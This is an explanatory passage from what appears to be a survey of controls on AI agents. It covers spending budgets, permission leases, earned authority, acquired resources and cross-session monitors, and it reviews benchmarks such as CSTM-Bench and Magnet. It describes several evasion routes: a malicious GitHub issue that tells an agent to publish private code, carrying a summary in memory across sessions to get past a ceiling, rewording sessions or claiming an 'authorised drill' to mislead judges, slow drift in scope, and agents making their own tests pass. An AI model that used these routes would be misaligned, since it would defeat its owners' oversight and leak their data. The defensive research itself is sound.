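Aboul-Magd's *T-Spec Examples for Audio-Video Bridging* gives the same bound for network traffic. If a company sets C to $250,000 and r to $250,000 a day, the agent could use $500,000 in 24 hours, twice the limit the company might expect, by emptying a full bucket and then spending the refill as it arrives. To keep every 24-hour period within $250,000, the company could choose a capacity of $50,000 and a refill of $200,000 a day. But the agent could then never take an action that costs more than $50,000, however long it had been idle.

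The table compares the most that each rule allows, in dollars of charges.

| Refill rule | In two minutes | In any 24 hours | In any 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 250,000 at midnight | 500,000 | 500,000 | 7,750,000 |
| Rolling 24-hour window of 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 7,500,000 |
| Bucket of 250,000, refill of 250,000 a day | about 250,350 | 500,000 | 7,750,000 |
| Bucket of 50,000, refill of 200,000 a day | about 50,280 | 250,000 | 6,050,000 |
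| 250,000 with no refill | 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |

The 30-day figure for the midnight reset is 31 times the daily limit because a 30-day period that starts in the middle of a day includes parts of 31 calendar days.

These limits apply when the ledger records a charge, which may not be when the agent acts. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* points out that network traffic can satisfy a limit at one router and break it at the next, because packets pile up on the way. Similarly, an agent could reserve its full budget today, hold the reservation until tomorrow and then act on both days' budgets at once. To prevent this, reservations should expire if the agent hasn't begun the action, and the ledger should date each charge from the action. But a reservation whose outcome is unknown must stay in place, even after the window has passed.

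### Slow accumulation and lifetime limits

All three refill rules limit how fast an agent can use its budget, but none limits the total it can use over an indefinite period. If a rule gives back at least q dollars every day, an agent that uses q dollars a day will never run out. After k days it will have used kq dollars, which eventually exceeds any fixed total. This is the same argument as for session limits, with refills in place of new sessions.

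An agent can waste too little money each day to attract attention. If it wastes 1,000 dollars a day, it uses only 0.4 per cent of a daily limit of 250,000 dollars, but it wastes 365,000 dollars in a year. A lower daily limit would slow the waste but not stop it.

Rate limits come from computer networks, where delaying requests often prevents overload. A server that can't handle a thousand requests in one second may handle them easily over an hour. Guan notes that rate limits suit cases where users can slow their requests without affecting the outcome. But leaking a thousand customer records over a year may do as much harm as leaking them in an hour.

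A lifetime limit never refills by itself. The grant in Zhu and Wang's authorization succession works this way, and Stripe offers an all-time limit for cards alongside daily and monthly ones. A refilling limit controls sudden losses but lets slow ones build up, so the ledger can check a lifetime limit as well and refuse any action that would exceed either.

A limit that spans several budget periods is hard to set. In one of Mohammadi's tests, an attacker spread a campaign over three periods, and resetting the budget each period let 72 per cent of it through. Adding a limit of 1.5 times the tolerance for all three periods either halted the agents' work or made no difference. Routine orders alone use about 85 per cent of the budget each period, or 2.55 times the tolerance over three, so they would exhaust that limit during the second period even without an attack.

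A lifetime limit therefore has to allow for the work the company expects. With routine charges of $212,500 a day, a $10 million limit would last 47 days, after which somebody would have to decide whether to grant more. A larger limit postpones that decision but also increases how much an agent could lose before anyone reviews it.

The right refill rule also depends on the kind of loss. A monthly refill makes sense for a purchasing budget if the company earns new money each month. It makes less sense for leaked records or deleted data, because time doesn't undo the harm. Those accounts could have only a lifetime limit, or could regain budget only when somebody confirms that the company has recovered the data. Mohammadi's design returns a charge after a cancellation or successful compensation, though the simulation did not test this. If the account also has a rolling window, the ledger must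 remove the original charge when it returns the amount. Otherwise, the agent would get the amount back again when the charge left the window.

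## Permissions that build up over time

An agent still has a permission after using it, whereas spending money reduces its balance. If the purchasing agent gets access to the customer list in March to check delivery addresses, and to outgoing mail in May to chase a late supplier, it keeps both until somebody withdraws them. Neither permission changes its monthly balance, but from May the two together allow it to leak the list.

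Permissions need a rule for when the agent loses them, whereas a spending budget needs a rule for when the agent gets money back.

### How permissions accumulate

Some permissions accumulate because a user approves an action once and never reconsiders it, as can happen with the "don't ask again" rules in Claude Code. Stored preferences can have a similar effect without any approval. Ding and colleagues describe how an agent that remembers a user's preference for fast checkout can, over many routine interactions, come to treat it as permission to skip the confirmation step. Because nobody granted this permission, a review of the agent's grants wouldn't reveal it. To prevent this, software outside the agent would have to require confirmation every time, whatever the agent remembers.

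Other permissions are too broad from the start. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store their projects in repositories. With one common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change data, in every repository the user can reach. It needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. The user could issue a narrower token, but the next task may require write access and the one after that may involve another repository, so it is easier to issue the broad token and leave it in place.

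Unneeded permissions cause no errors, so people rarely notice them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, which found that 99.8 per cent had more permissions than they needed. These workflows follow fixed scripts, so the permissions they need are much easier to predict than an agent's.

An agent can also acquire permissions as it works. It may open an account with a supplier, or receive a key to a cloud service, and save the details. If it finds them in a later session, it can use the account or key, even though nobody decided that it should have access in that session.

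Researchers have paid little attention to taking permissions away. Only 72 of the 435 works in the survey by Ding and colleagues deal with authority. The survey found ways to grant and check permissions, but almost none to revoke them as circumstances change, let them expire with age, or establish afterwards whether a permission was still valid when the agent used it. Only 27 works offered any way to reverse decisions based on stored information, and none reported how well recovery worked after that information was corrupted.

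These counts are approximate. When a second person independently labelled 236 of the works, agreement on labels such as "authority" was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. The gap also seems to be narrowing, since the share of works that cover forgetting, auditing or reversing stored information rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 46 per cent in 2026.

### From risk tokens to permission budgets

A budget could limit permissions if each one used up part of it. Parkinson and colleagues trace this idea to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. The report proposed measuring the risk of access to secret information in tokens. One token would stand for the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance see one document, in electronic form only, for one day. Riskier access would require more tokens, and employees might receive a new supply each year.

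Later schemes let employees trade tokens or gave them periodic budgets for exceptional access. The most complete design, published in 2012 and 2013, was budget-aware role-based access control. In ordinary role-based access control, people get their permissions through roles such as buyer or accountant. The budget-aware version also charged them for each use, from a budget that expired at the end of every round, and more powerful roles cost more. The price was infinite for combining permissions that the organisation wanted to keep apart, such as placing an order and approving its payment.

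The designers worried that budgeting would burden people, that users would spend whatever they had left before a round ended, and that somebody would have to decide how much of the budget each task used. Comparing these amounts at every step doesn't burden software. But the scheme also relied on people wanting to save their budget to avoid the audit they could expect if they ran out. The prospect of an audit doesn't deter an agent, so the system has to enforce the budget.

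### Elastic least privilege

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. Under what Parkinson and colleagues call elastic least privilege, an agent starts with few permissions, borrows more when it needs them, and gives them back. The agent has a budget that shrinks for as long as it holds a borrowed permission, even if the permission goes unused, whereas earlier schemes mostly deducted from a budget for each access.

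The agent's baseline is the set of permissions it always holds, which don't count against its budget. The envelope is the larger set it can borrow from without its owner changing the policy. The ceiling rules out certain operations and combinations, whatever the budget. The issuer, a component outside the agent, hands out the credentials and enforces these limits.

The ceiling might always forbid deleting a repository. It also forbids any session from combining untrusted content, sensitive data, and a way for the agent to send data out or change something outside. If a session had all three, a malicious instruction in the untrusted content could make the agent leak the sensitive data.

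The price per minute of everything the agent has borrowed is

ρ = s × Σ hᵢwᵢ,

where the sum covers each borrowed permission i. The weight wᵢ reflects how powerful the permission is, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination:

s = 1 / (1 − φ),

where φ is the fraction of the combination that the session already has. With one of the three properties above, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The third would make the price infinite, but the issuer refuses the request before calculating a price.

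Because s applies to every permission the agent has borrowed, adding one can make all the others more expensive. The agent therefore saves nothing by building up a dangerous combination gradually.

The factor hᵢ makes repeated requests more expensive:

hᵢ = 1 + λ Σ 2^(−a/T).

This sum covers all earlier requests, including refused ones, and a is the age of each when the agent makes the new request. Each request initially adds λ to the factor, and this addition halves every T minutes. In the paper's example, λ is 0.25 and T is 30 minutes, so one request made 30 minutes earlier raises the price of a new one by 12.5 per cent.

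Every borrowed permission is a lease with a maximum duration, which is shorter for more powerful permissions, such as 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. Holding a permission uses up the agent's budget, so the agent can return it early to save budget. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws everything the agent has borrowed. The budget refills like a token bucket and belongs to the owner's credential lineage, so sub-agents and new sessions don't get a new budget.

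The agent sees the prices before it acts, which is meant to encourage it to choose the less powerful option. In a benchmark of 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30 per cent of cases. Nobody has yet tested whether showing them prices would change this.

### A limit on authority held over time

The budget yields something close to a running total for permissions. Let e be the combined weight of everything the agent has borrowed at a given moment. Over a period of t minutes, and leaving aside any extra budget the owner approves,

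∫ e dt ≤ b + rt,

where b is the budget at the start and r is the refill per minute. Read access to one repository for one minute counts as 1 unit-minute. With a capacity of 600 and a refill of 5 a minute, the agent can hold at most 600 + 5 × 1,440 = 7,800 unit-minutes in a day. That would be enough for read access to five repositories around the clock, with 600 left over.

The actual maximum is lower whenever s or h is above 1. In the paper's example, the baseline includes untrusted content, so s is at least 1.5 and the agent can hold no more than 5,200 unit-minutes in a day.

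This formula limits how much authority an agent holds and for how long, but not the harm the agent does with that authority. For example, an agent can copy a repository in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore apply the ceiling to authority whose misuse cannot be undone, or require approval for each use. The limit also grows by 7,200 unit-minutes with each additional day because the budget refills.

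Baseline permissions don't count towards the total. If an agent borrows the same permission in enough of its recent tasks, an audit proposes that the owner add it to the baseline. The audit also proposes removing baseline permissions that the agent no longer uses. But an owner who accepts one reasonable addition after another could still end up with an agent whose most dangerous permissions don't count towards the total.

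The issuer can count only the permissions it has issued. For instance, a tool may have its own database login, and an agent that can call the tool can use that access without the issuer granting it. Parkinson and colleagues assume that every route to access passes through the issuer, and they consider this their most demanding assumption.

### A misdirected coding agent

In the paper's worked example, a user has one public repository, contributes to another and owns 48 private ones. The agent's baseline lets it read issues in the two public repositories, and each task runs in a new session.

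The user first asks the agent to fix a failing build in the user's public repository. The agent borrows read access to the code, which uses 1.5 units a minute. After six minutes it has found the fault and borrows write access too, which raises the rate to 14 units a minute. Six minutes later it returns both permissions, having used 93 units. Borrowing both at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would have used 240.

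At minute 90, the agent starts summarising issues in the other public repository. One issue contains a malicious instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it through a pull request, a proposed change that others can read.

| Minute | What the agent requests | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 92 to 99 | Read access to eight private repositories, one a minute | The issuer grants all eight, and the price climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute |
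| 96 | Permission to open a pull request | The issuer refuses because of the ceiling |
| 100 | Read access to a ninth private repository | The budget is too low, so the issuer asks the owner |
| After 100 | Read access to 21 more | The issuer adds them to the same question |
| Just after 110 | Nothing new | The budget runs out, and the issuer withdraws all eight permissions |
| 125 | Permission to open a pull request | The issuer refuses again because the session has held private data |
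| 130 | Nothing new | The question to the owner expires |

The first private repository already cost 16 per cent more than it would have without earlier requests, because the two requests from the build fix still counted. Those requests came from a different session, so this part of the agent's history carries over between sessions.

The case is an illustration, not an experiment. Parkinson and colleagues generated the figures with a short simulation and chose settings that would make the model's behaviour visible. The figures don't show how a real agent would respond to prices or how often an attack would unfold this way.

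The ceiling prevented the leak. The budget only limited how many private repositories the agent could hold and for how long, and it ran out because the requests came in a burst. With the same settings, an agent that borrowed one private repository every ten minutes and returned it after a minute would use about 6 units each time, while the budget gained 50. It could go through all 48 private repositories in eight hours without needing the owner's approval.

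### What happens to the ceiling when a session ends

The issuer refused the second pull request because its record of the session still included sensitive data, although the agent had lost access to the private repositories 15 minutes earlier. This record lasts only as long as the session, so the agent starts the next one without the sensitive-data property and can ask again for permission to open a pull request.

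Parkinson and colleagues address the build-up of permissions by having the issuer create a session only when the owner starts a task. The agent therefore can't clear its record by asking for a new session, and sub-agents inherit the record. The protection assumes that the agent's context, memory and caches disappear when the session ends.

Many agents keep their memory between sessions, so such an agent can get around the ceiling by waiting for the owner's next task. Suppose it reads private code on Monday and saves a summary in its memory. On Tuesday, the owner asks it to update the public repository, and it loads the summary. Monday's session combines untrusted content with sensitive data, and Tuesday's combines untrusted content with a channel to the outside. Each session has only two of the three properties, so the ceiling permits both, and the agent can publish the summary. A similar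 split between two sessions got past *Bounded Agents*.

Storing the summary in a private repository wouldn't work, because reading it back would mark Tuesday's session as sensitive. The danger comes from places the issuer doesn't label, such as memory files, local folders and caches.

Some agents start on a schedule or in response to a message. If a new public issue can start a session, an outsider can decide when the agent's record resets. The rule that the owner starts every task excludes such agents, unless the issuer treats all their runs as one long session.

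The issuer could instead attach labels to whatever a session stores, so that loading Monday's summary would mark Tuesday's session as sensitive. This fits the warning by Parkinson and colleagues that a new session isn't enough if it acquires the same properties again. But labels spread, so if the agent loads its whole memory every time, one sensitive note would prevent it from ever writing to a public repository in a session with untrusted content. The owner would have to approve exceptions or use a trusted process to remove the private material. Parkinson's team suggests both for legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project, but has tested neither.

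### Authority that an agent earns

Leases expire no matter how well the agent behaves, but many companies would rather give a reliable agent more freedom over time. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) examines how to do this when the agent keeps changing, for example by learning skills or adding tools.

Their design fixes an effect ceiling B, the set of effects that the agent may ever cause under the grant, when the user issues it. If the software proposes a set of permissions P′ at some later point, the agent receives

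P = P′ ∩ B,

which is the part of the proposal that lies within the ceiling. The software can always reduce the agent's permissions. It can expand them only if the agent meets stated conditions, such as passing tests, and no evidence can raise B. That takes a new grant from the user.

The grant also lists the kinds of change after which it remains valid. Zhang and Zhang call this list a transition envelope. It is different from the envelope in elastic least privilege, which is a set of permissions. If the agent switches to another company's model and the list doesn't include that change, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if the action is well below the ceiling. A new phase of the work can also lead to suspension. An agent that moves from testing code to publishing it may keep the same model and tools, but its mistakes now have larger consequences.

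The ceiling has to stay fixed because the agent often produces the evidence used to grant it permissions. An agent that runs its own tests may be able to make them pass. If it can earn every permission below the ceiling this way, the ceiling is the only limit the user is guaranteed, even if the agent has few permissions now. Zhang and Zhang show that guaranteeing a lower limit requires evidence the session can't produce, such as a person's signature or an independent evaluation. Schemes that remove the last limit after enough good performance guarantee no fixed limit.

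Earned permissions also tend to accumulate. Once the agent has passed a test, that evidence remains, and nothing in the basic rules requires the software to reduce the agent's authority. That authority will probably rise to the ceiling and stay there. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing any permission that the agent hasn't used for a certain number of steps. This reduces the permissions the agent usually holds but not the maximum, because the agent can earn a removed permission again in the same way.

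Several grants together can allow more than any one of them does. The proof shows that every effect falls under at least one ceiling that a user issued. But the purchasing agent could read the customer list under the March grant and send mail under the May grant, and so leak the list without exceeding either ceiling. Even under a single grant, the proof doesn't cover information that moves between two permitted actions. The paper contains no measurements. It proposes a study of how often old grants survive a change, and leaves open how to revoke authority across generations of an agent.

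### Resources that an agent acquires

The owner may not know about an account or key that the agent obtained from an outside company. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes deciding separately whether the agent may use what it has bought or received.

In the paper's main example, an agent is allowed to spend 20 dollars on an isolated computer with read-only access. The payment is correct and the provider delivers, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. Checks on the price, the order and the delivery would all pass. A free account can be just as dangerous, but a spending ledger would record its cost as zero.

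The system therefore quarantines every acquired resource so that the agent can't reach it. A separate program queries the provider to find out what the resource can actually do, and the monitor compares the result with the owner's rules. If the resource passes, the agent receives a reference to it but never the credential itself. Each protected use requires a new check and a single-use permit.

The rules cover all the acquired resources that are active at the same time. One rule might let an agent read sensitive data or publish outside the company, but not both. Another might limit it to one active helper agent. Zhu and Wang apply the rules jointly to all grants with the same issuer, controlling party and policy version. A new grant therefore doesn't reset the count, and four aliases of one agent can't each obtain a helper. When the policy changes, the system must block everything active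 under the old version before a new count begins.

This record has to be separate from the spending ledger because a credential may still work after the agent returns the service and gets its money back. The ledger may restore the budget, but the monitor keeps counting the credential until the provider confirms its destruction or the receiving service permanently blocks it. Until then, an agent limited to one active credential can't obtain another.

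In the tests, the software accepted all 20 harmless cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, and an independently written checker gave the same result every time. A separate test set a limit of one active resource of a given kind and used two grants that differed only in their identifiers. The system would have accepted either resource alone but did not allow both to be active. The full sequence of checks took a median of about 2 milliseconds, not counting storage or network delays.

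Zhu and Wang also connected the design to parts of two existing coding agents and to Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers. Both harmless test cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorised request to start a container. The tests support the design's logic, but no language model chose the actions, and the design remains untested with real outside providers.

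Real providers may not supply the information that the monitor needs. Zhu and Wang checked 32 excerpts from five public sources, four of them protocols for agents or online commerce, for each of 39 pieces of information required to approve a resource. The information was missing in 1,230 of the 1,248 checks. A company would have to get most of it from its own records or by inspecting each resource, and the monitor would have to leave a resource in quarantine if any essential information was missing.

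The rule against holding two resources together has the opposite gap to elastic least privilege. The rule applies across sessions and grants, but only to resources that are currently active. An agent could read sensitive data, give up that access and then obtain a publishing credential while the data remained in its memory. To catch this, the monitor would have to keep the sensitive-data label after the access ended, including across sessions.

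## Judging the scope of work across sessions

Suppose the purchasing agent's job is to restock office supplies. In one session it compares the prices of several paper suppliers. In the next it asks one of them for a quote on a year's deliveries, and a week later it moves the company's regular orders to that supplier. Each step is normal for a purchasing agent, costs little and uses permissions the agent properly holds. But together the steps replace the company's supplier, which nobody asked the agent to do.

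A spending total wouldn't catch this, because the steps have no common unit. A rule against combining certain permissions wouldn't work either, since the same steps would be fine if the company had asked for a new supplier. A person or program has to compare the agent's work history with what the company authorised.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this kind of gradual overreach "authorization drift". It may involve the data the agent uses, its tools, the people and systems it affects, or how long its work lasts. For example, an agent with a one-off task might keep data for later sessions or schedule follow-up work. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to find free meeting slots in the calendar. The assistant finds them and then searches related emails. The platform permits the search because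 the assistant has standing access to email, but the user authorised only a look at the calendar.

### Judgement and arithmetic

Anyone can check whether U + R + a ≤ B by adding up the entries in the ledger, but there is no similar check for scope. Two careful managers might disagree about whether asking for a year's quote was still part of restocking, and a language model might change its answer when someone rewords the request.

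A simple test is sometimes enough to show that an agent exceeded its scope. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within agreed boundaries. In one task, an agent looks for a code in a helpdesk ticket it can't see. It can get the code only by reassigning the ticket to itself, which is out of scope, so having the code proves the violation. When such a test is uninformative, a judging agent has to read the full sequence of actions.

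A judge can miss a violation or flag harmless work. Its recall is the share of violations it catches, its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A judge needs a fuller record than a spending ledger, including the requests, the agent's actions and the wording of the grant.

### CSTM-Bench

In April 2026, Ari Azarafrooz of the security company Intrinsec AI released CSTM-Bench, a benchmark for such judges, with the paper *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*. The benchmark covers 26 categories of attack and uses seven short written policies to define violations. For example, the policy for a customer-support agent lets it answer questions about products and orders but forbids it to share credentials.

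The benchmark has two sets of 54 scenarios. Each set contains one attack from every category, 14 scenarios of ordinary work and 14 harmless look-alikes. Some look-alikes add one more request after a long run of routine approvals, and others divide an instruction between agents working in parallel. The final request in a look-alike is always within the policy, so any flag is a false alarm.

In the first set, every attack contains at least one session that looks wrong by itself. For the second set, a language model reworded those sessions to look authorised. In 12 of the 26 attacks, no single session then revealed the violation. (The paper's text also gives the number as 14, but its results show 12.)

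Azarafrooz compared three readers, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first judges each session separately and flags the scenario if any session looks wrong. The second reads the full log of messages in a single call. The third reads a memory of at most 50 fragments selected by a filter.

| Reader | Attacks caught, first set | Attacks caught, second set | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, look-alikes |
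|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Bounded memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The false alarms are the same for both sets because the harmless scenarios didn't change. On the second set, the first two readers lost nearly half their recall, while the bounded memory lost about a quarter. The paper defines "precision" as 1 minus the false-alarm rate, which makes the three readers' precision 57, 75 and 89 per cent. By the usual definition, their precision on the second set was 54, 65 and 86 per cent.

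### Why more history did not help

The full log never took up more than 15 per cent of the model's context window, so truncation doesn't explain the attacks that the full-log reader missed. In six attacks from the second set, the single-session judge flagged at least one session, while the full-log reader flagged nothing despite having read the same session. Azarafrooz attributes this to dilution, because a few suspicious messages among 20 to 40 sessions of apparently authorised work can look like minor irregularities in a routine job.

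Wording also misled both readers. When sessions described the work as an approved test or a compliance exercise, the model often accepted the description, even though the log still contained the details that connected the sessions.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) cites similar results from other groups. Arike and colleagues found that monitors often do better when they see less. Hills and colleagues studied an agent that spread a hidden side task over several proposed code changes. Showing monitors more history didn't help, but a monitor that kept track of growing suspicion caught the agent.

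A history can also contain messages written to influence the judge. In some CSTM-Bench scenarios, the final session includes a claim that the earlier ones were an authorised drill. The judge cannot verify this from the log, so the benchmark counts the attack as missed if the judge withdraws its alarm. A company could avoid the problem by recording authorisations in a separate ledger and ignoring any that appear only in the conversation.

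### What the bounded memory discards

The filter converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how far it is from the embeddings of examples that comply with the agent's policy. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the message enters the memory with a weight that reflects how unusual it is. When the memory holds more than 50 entries, the software merges two similar ones and shows the judge only the text of the heavier one. The judge reads the entries in order of weight, not order of arrival.

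The memory can therefore lose messages that look ordinary, texts that resemble an entry with more weight, and the order of events. In the supplier example, it would probably never store the price comparison. The bounded-memory reader missed one attack that the full-log reader caught. In that attack, someone changed identity between sessions, and the reworded messages no longer seemed unusual enough.

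CSTM-Bench offers little evidence about what happens when the memory is full, because its attack scenarios contained between 22 and 40 messages, too few to fill the 50 places under the published rules. The improvement must have come from the filter, from the judge's instructions, which differed from the full-log reader's, or from both. Azarafrooz leaves open how much each contributed.

The bounded memory also had little advantage over the full log on the attacks that most needed a history. Of the 12 attacks that no single session revealed, it caught six and the full log caught five. Of the other 14, it caught 13 and the full log caught eight. Its main benefit was therefore to keep visible signs of an attack from being overlooked, and there is little evidence that it can detect a violation from sessions that all look harmless.

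Even the overall difference is uncertain with so few scenarios. For the second set, the 95 per cent confidence interval for recall is 54 to 86 per cent for the bounded memory and 32 to 68 per cent for the full log. Azarafrooz advises treating every figure as directional. All the scenarios were constructed, the judges and the rewriter came from one model family, and nobody had optimised the prompts. The two readers with a history gave one verdict per scenario, so their results don't show whether an alarm would have come in time.

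### Independent tests

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* provided an early set of tests for defences that take previous requests into account. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested cross-session detection by comparing three detectors on 336 scenarios. Recall was 44.6 per cent for a detector that judged each session separately, 72.0 per cent for one that kept the 20 most suspicious messages, and 75.0 per cent for their own design, Magnet. Precision was about 95 per cent for all three, and F1, which combines precision and recall, was 61.0, 81.8 and 84.0 per cent respectively.

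Magnet turns part of the judgement into counting. Experts list the components that each kind of attack requires, and a model decides which of them the agent's output in a session contains. If vⱼ is the list of yes-or-no answers for session j, the user's inventory after n sessions is

V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ,

where ∨ means that a component counts as present if it appeared in at least one session. Magnet flags the user when the inventory contains a chosen fraction of the components for any attack. For a change of supplier, the components might be a quote, a new account and a transferred order, so an agent with the first two would have two out of three.

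The counting is exact, but it depends on the model's answers and on someone having listed the right components. Unless old entries expire, the inventory never shrinks, so years of honest work could fill it.

Repeating a session doesn't increase Magnet's count, but it can fill a bounded memory with copies. When Isak and Dressman repeated one session 25 times, the 20-message memory's recall fell from 59 to 43 per cent and Magnet's fell from 73 to 66. The results in between were uneven, and with 15 copies the memory did better than Magnet, at 71 per cent against 62. The study also covered only two kinds of harm.

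*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that looks for evidence spread across user accounts. It scores each request and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reviews the group's most suspicious requests together. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 65.8 per cent of attacks while refusing requests in 1.47 per cent of harmless conversations. At the same false-alarm rate, a monitor without this cross-user history caught 55 per cent. The advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew very large.

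These studies suggest that a selected or structured history helps, but they all concern deliberate attacks. An agent that drifts into choosing a new supplier may do nothing that resembles an attack, and the studies don't show how well the same methods would detect that drift.

### False alarms over many sessions

If a judge wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless sessions and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n sessions is

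1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per run gives the purchasing agent, which runs 120 times a month, a 70 per cent chance of at least one false alarm each month. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) tested a detector set to flag 5 per cent of harmless model calls. Halting an agent at the detector's first alarm would have stopped most harmless episodes.

Benchmarks can also make flags seem more reliable than they would be in practice. Nearly half the scenarios in CSTM-Bench are attacks. If only one history in 100 contained a violation, about 6 per cent of the bounded memory's flags would be correct, based on its results from the second set. This assumes the other histories had the benchmark's mix of ordinary work and look-alikes, and the figure would be higher if look-alikes were rarer. *SITO* (2026) found the same effect in a commercial service that screens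 text for harmful content. If 1 per cent of messages were harmful, between 18 and 36 per cent of flags would be correct in three of the six categories tested.

Keeping a history can cause false alarms. In an early version of Brown and colleagues' system, ambiguous messages stayed in memory too long and kept raising suspicion. The team reduced the problem by removing duplicates and showing the reviewing model only the most suspicious items.

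The choice of harmless test cases also affects the measured false-alarm rate. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) retested a detector of planted memories on 4,160 harmless sessions. The detector flagged every session in which the agent consulted its memory before sending an email, which is normal behaviour for an agent with a memory. The earlier false-alarm rate had come from sessions with planted memories in which the attack failed, so it did not measure false alarms in ordinary use.

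### What a judgement may trigger

A flag could lead the system to refuse the next action, send the case for review or narrow the agent's grant. Refusal has to come before the action, but not so early that it stops legitimate work. In the supplier example, an alarm at the price comparison would be too early, and one after the orders had moved would be too late. Pramod and colleagues count an alarm as timely only if it comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the point when the harmful goal is completed. Within single conversations, every monitor they tested timed its alarms poorly when a harmful task had been split into steps.

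Refusals can disrupt a lot of honest work. In the test with 100 times as much harmless traffic, the system by Brown and colleagues refused requests in 4.3 per cent of harmless conversations when set to catch 85 per cent of attacks. The monitor without a history refused requests in 9 per cent at the same catch rate. Even the lower rate would affect about 1,170 of 27,200 conversations.

Review avoids automatic refusals but takes time. Brown and colleagues limit the delay by using a second model only for suspicious groups, so about 99 per cent of traffic is hardly affected. If people do the review, a high false-alarm rate could give them more cases than they can examine properly.

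Narrowing the agent's permissions lets some work continue. The company could stop the agent from opening supplier accounts or moving regular orders, while still letting it buy paper from the current supplier. A false alarm would then disrupt less work than if it stopped the agent completely, and even a late alarm could prevent the next unauthorised step.

*ClawSentry* (2026), a security monitor for agents, restricts what such judgements can do. Its check of the session's scope can defer or block an action but can't loosen another decision, and only the operator can widen the scope. If an agent seems to be retrying a refused action in a different form, a language model may judge whether the two are related. If it finds that they are, the action goes to review, but the model can't decide the outcome. Under such rules, an agent is still subject to its spending limit and ceiling even if the judge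 misses a violation.

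## Who may raise or reset the limit

A spending limit can still protect a company when a judge misreads an agent's work, but not after somebody raises the limit or resets the count to zero. Suppose the purchasing agent has already spent its $2,000 for the month when a printer breaks, and the repair costs $300. If a manager raises the monthly limit to $2,300, the agent can also spend an extra $300 in every later month, or $3,600 over the following year. If the manager resets the count instead, the agent can spend another $2,000 that month, when it needs only $300. The manager can avoid both problems by approving only the repair.

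Let A be the total that people approve in a month beyond the limit B. The agent's use U then satisfies

U ≤ B + A.

The ledger enforces B, but A depends on whoever gives the approvals.

### When the balance runs out

Elastic least privilege handles an empty budget with a restricted top-up. If the owner approves a request that the budget can't cover, the issuer adds the amount the approved permissions will use over their leases. For example, reading one private repository for an hour at 3 units a minute would require a top-up of 180 units. The agent can use this credit only for the approved permissions, within the same session and task, and the credit expires when the leases end. If the agent finishes after 20 minutes, it can't use the other 120 units for something else. Top-ups never let the agent exceed the ceiling.

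With top-ups included, the limit on authority held over time becomes

∫ e dt ≤ b + rt + Δ,

where Δ is the sum of all top-ups granted during the period. Parkinson and colleagues put no cap on Δ. Each top-up expires, but the agent can ask for another in its next task, so the total still depends on how often the owner agrees.

The Irreversibility Budget charges an approved exception to a separate, audited account and leaves the ordinary budget unchanged. The records therefore distinguish losses that somebody chose to risk from losses that the ledger failed to prevent. In one of Mohammadi's simulations, an authority could approve up to 50 exceptions in each budget period. After the price alert had emptied the budget, these exceptions raised the share of orders that went through to 93 per cent. They also added 75,000 dollars of approved exposure, or 30 per cent of the tenant's tolerance.

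The simulation counts a run as an overrun only if unapproved losses exceed the tolerance, so approved losses could grow very large without registering as a failure. Capping the number of exceptions does little to prevent this, because 50 orders at the $50,000 maximum would carry $1.3 million in charges. The exception account needs its own dollar limit, and the person who approves exceptions needs to see the combined total.

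Zhu and Wang's authorization succession replaces top-ups with new grants from an outside authority, so the agents can't enlarge their own budget. But a new grant also means stopping every active version of the agent, which is a lot of disruption for a 300-dollar repair. The method suits a lasting change in workload better than an occasional shortage.

### An invoice and a larger proposal

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that also keeps one-off approvals separate from standing limits. All five authors are executives of ChainIT, the company that developed the protocol. The paper illustrates the protocol with a scenario and reports no tests.

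In the scenario, a company called Acme lets a procurement agent pay approved cloud-services vendors without asking anyone. The agent may spend up to $5,000 on each payment and $25,000 in total each month. Only the monthly limit is cumulative. Without it, the agent could make any number of $5,000 payments.

The agent receives an invoice for 3,800 dollars from an established vendor. The protocol handles it in these steps:

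1. The agent prepares a full description of the payment, including the payee, the destination account and the amount.
2. The software computes a digest of this description, a short value that changes if any detail changes.
3. A rules engine checks the agent's authority, the vendor's status and the other conditions that Acme has set.
4. The ledger reserves 3,800 dollars of the monthly allowance in one indivisible step.
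5. The system issues a credential that works once, for a payment with exactly this digest.
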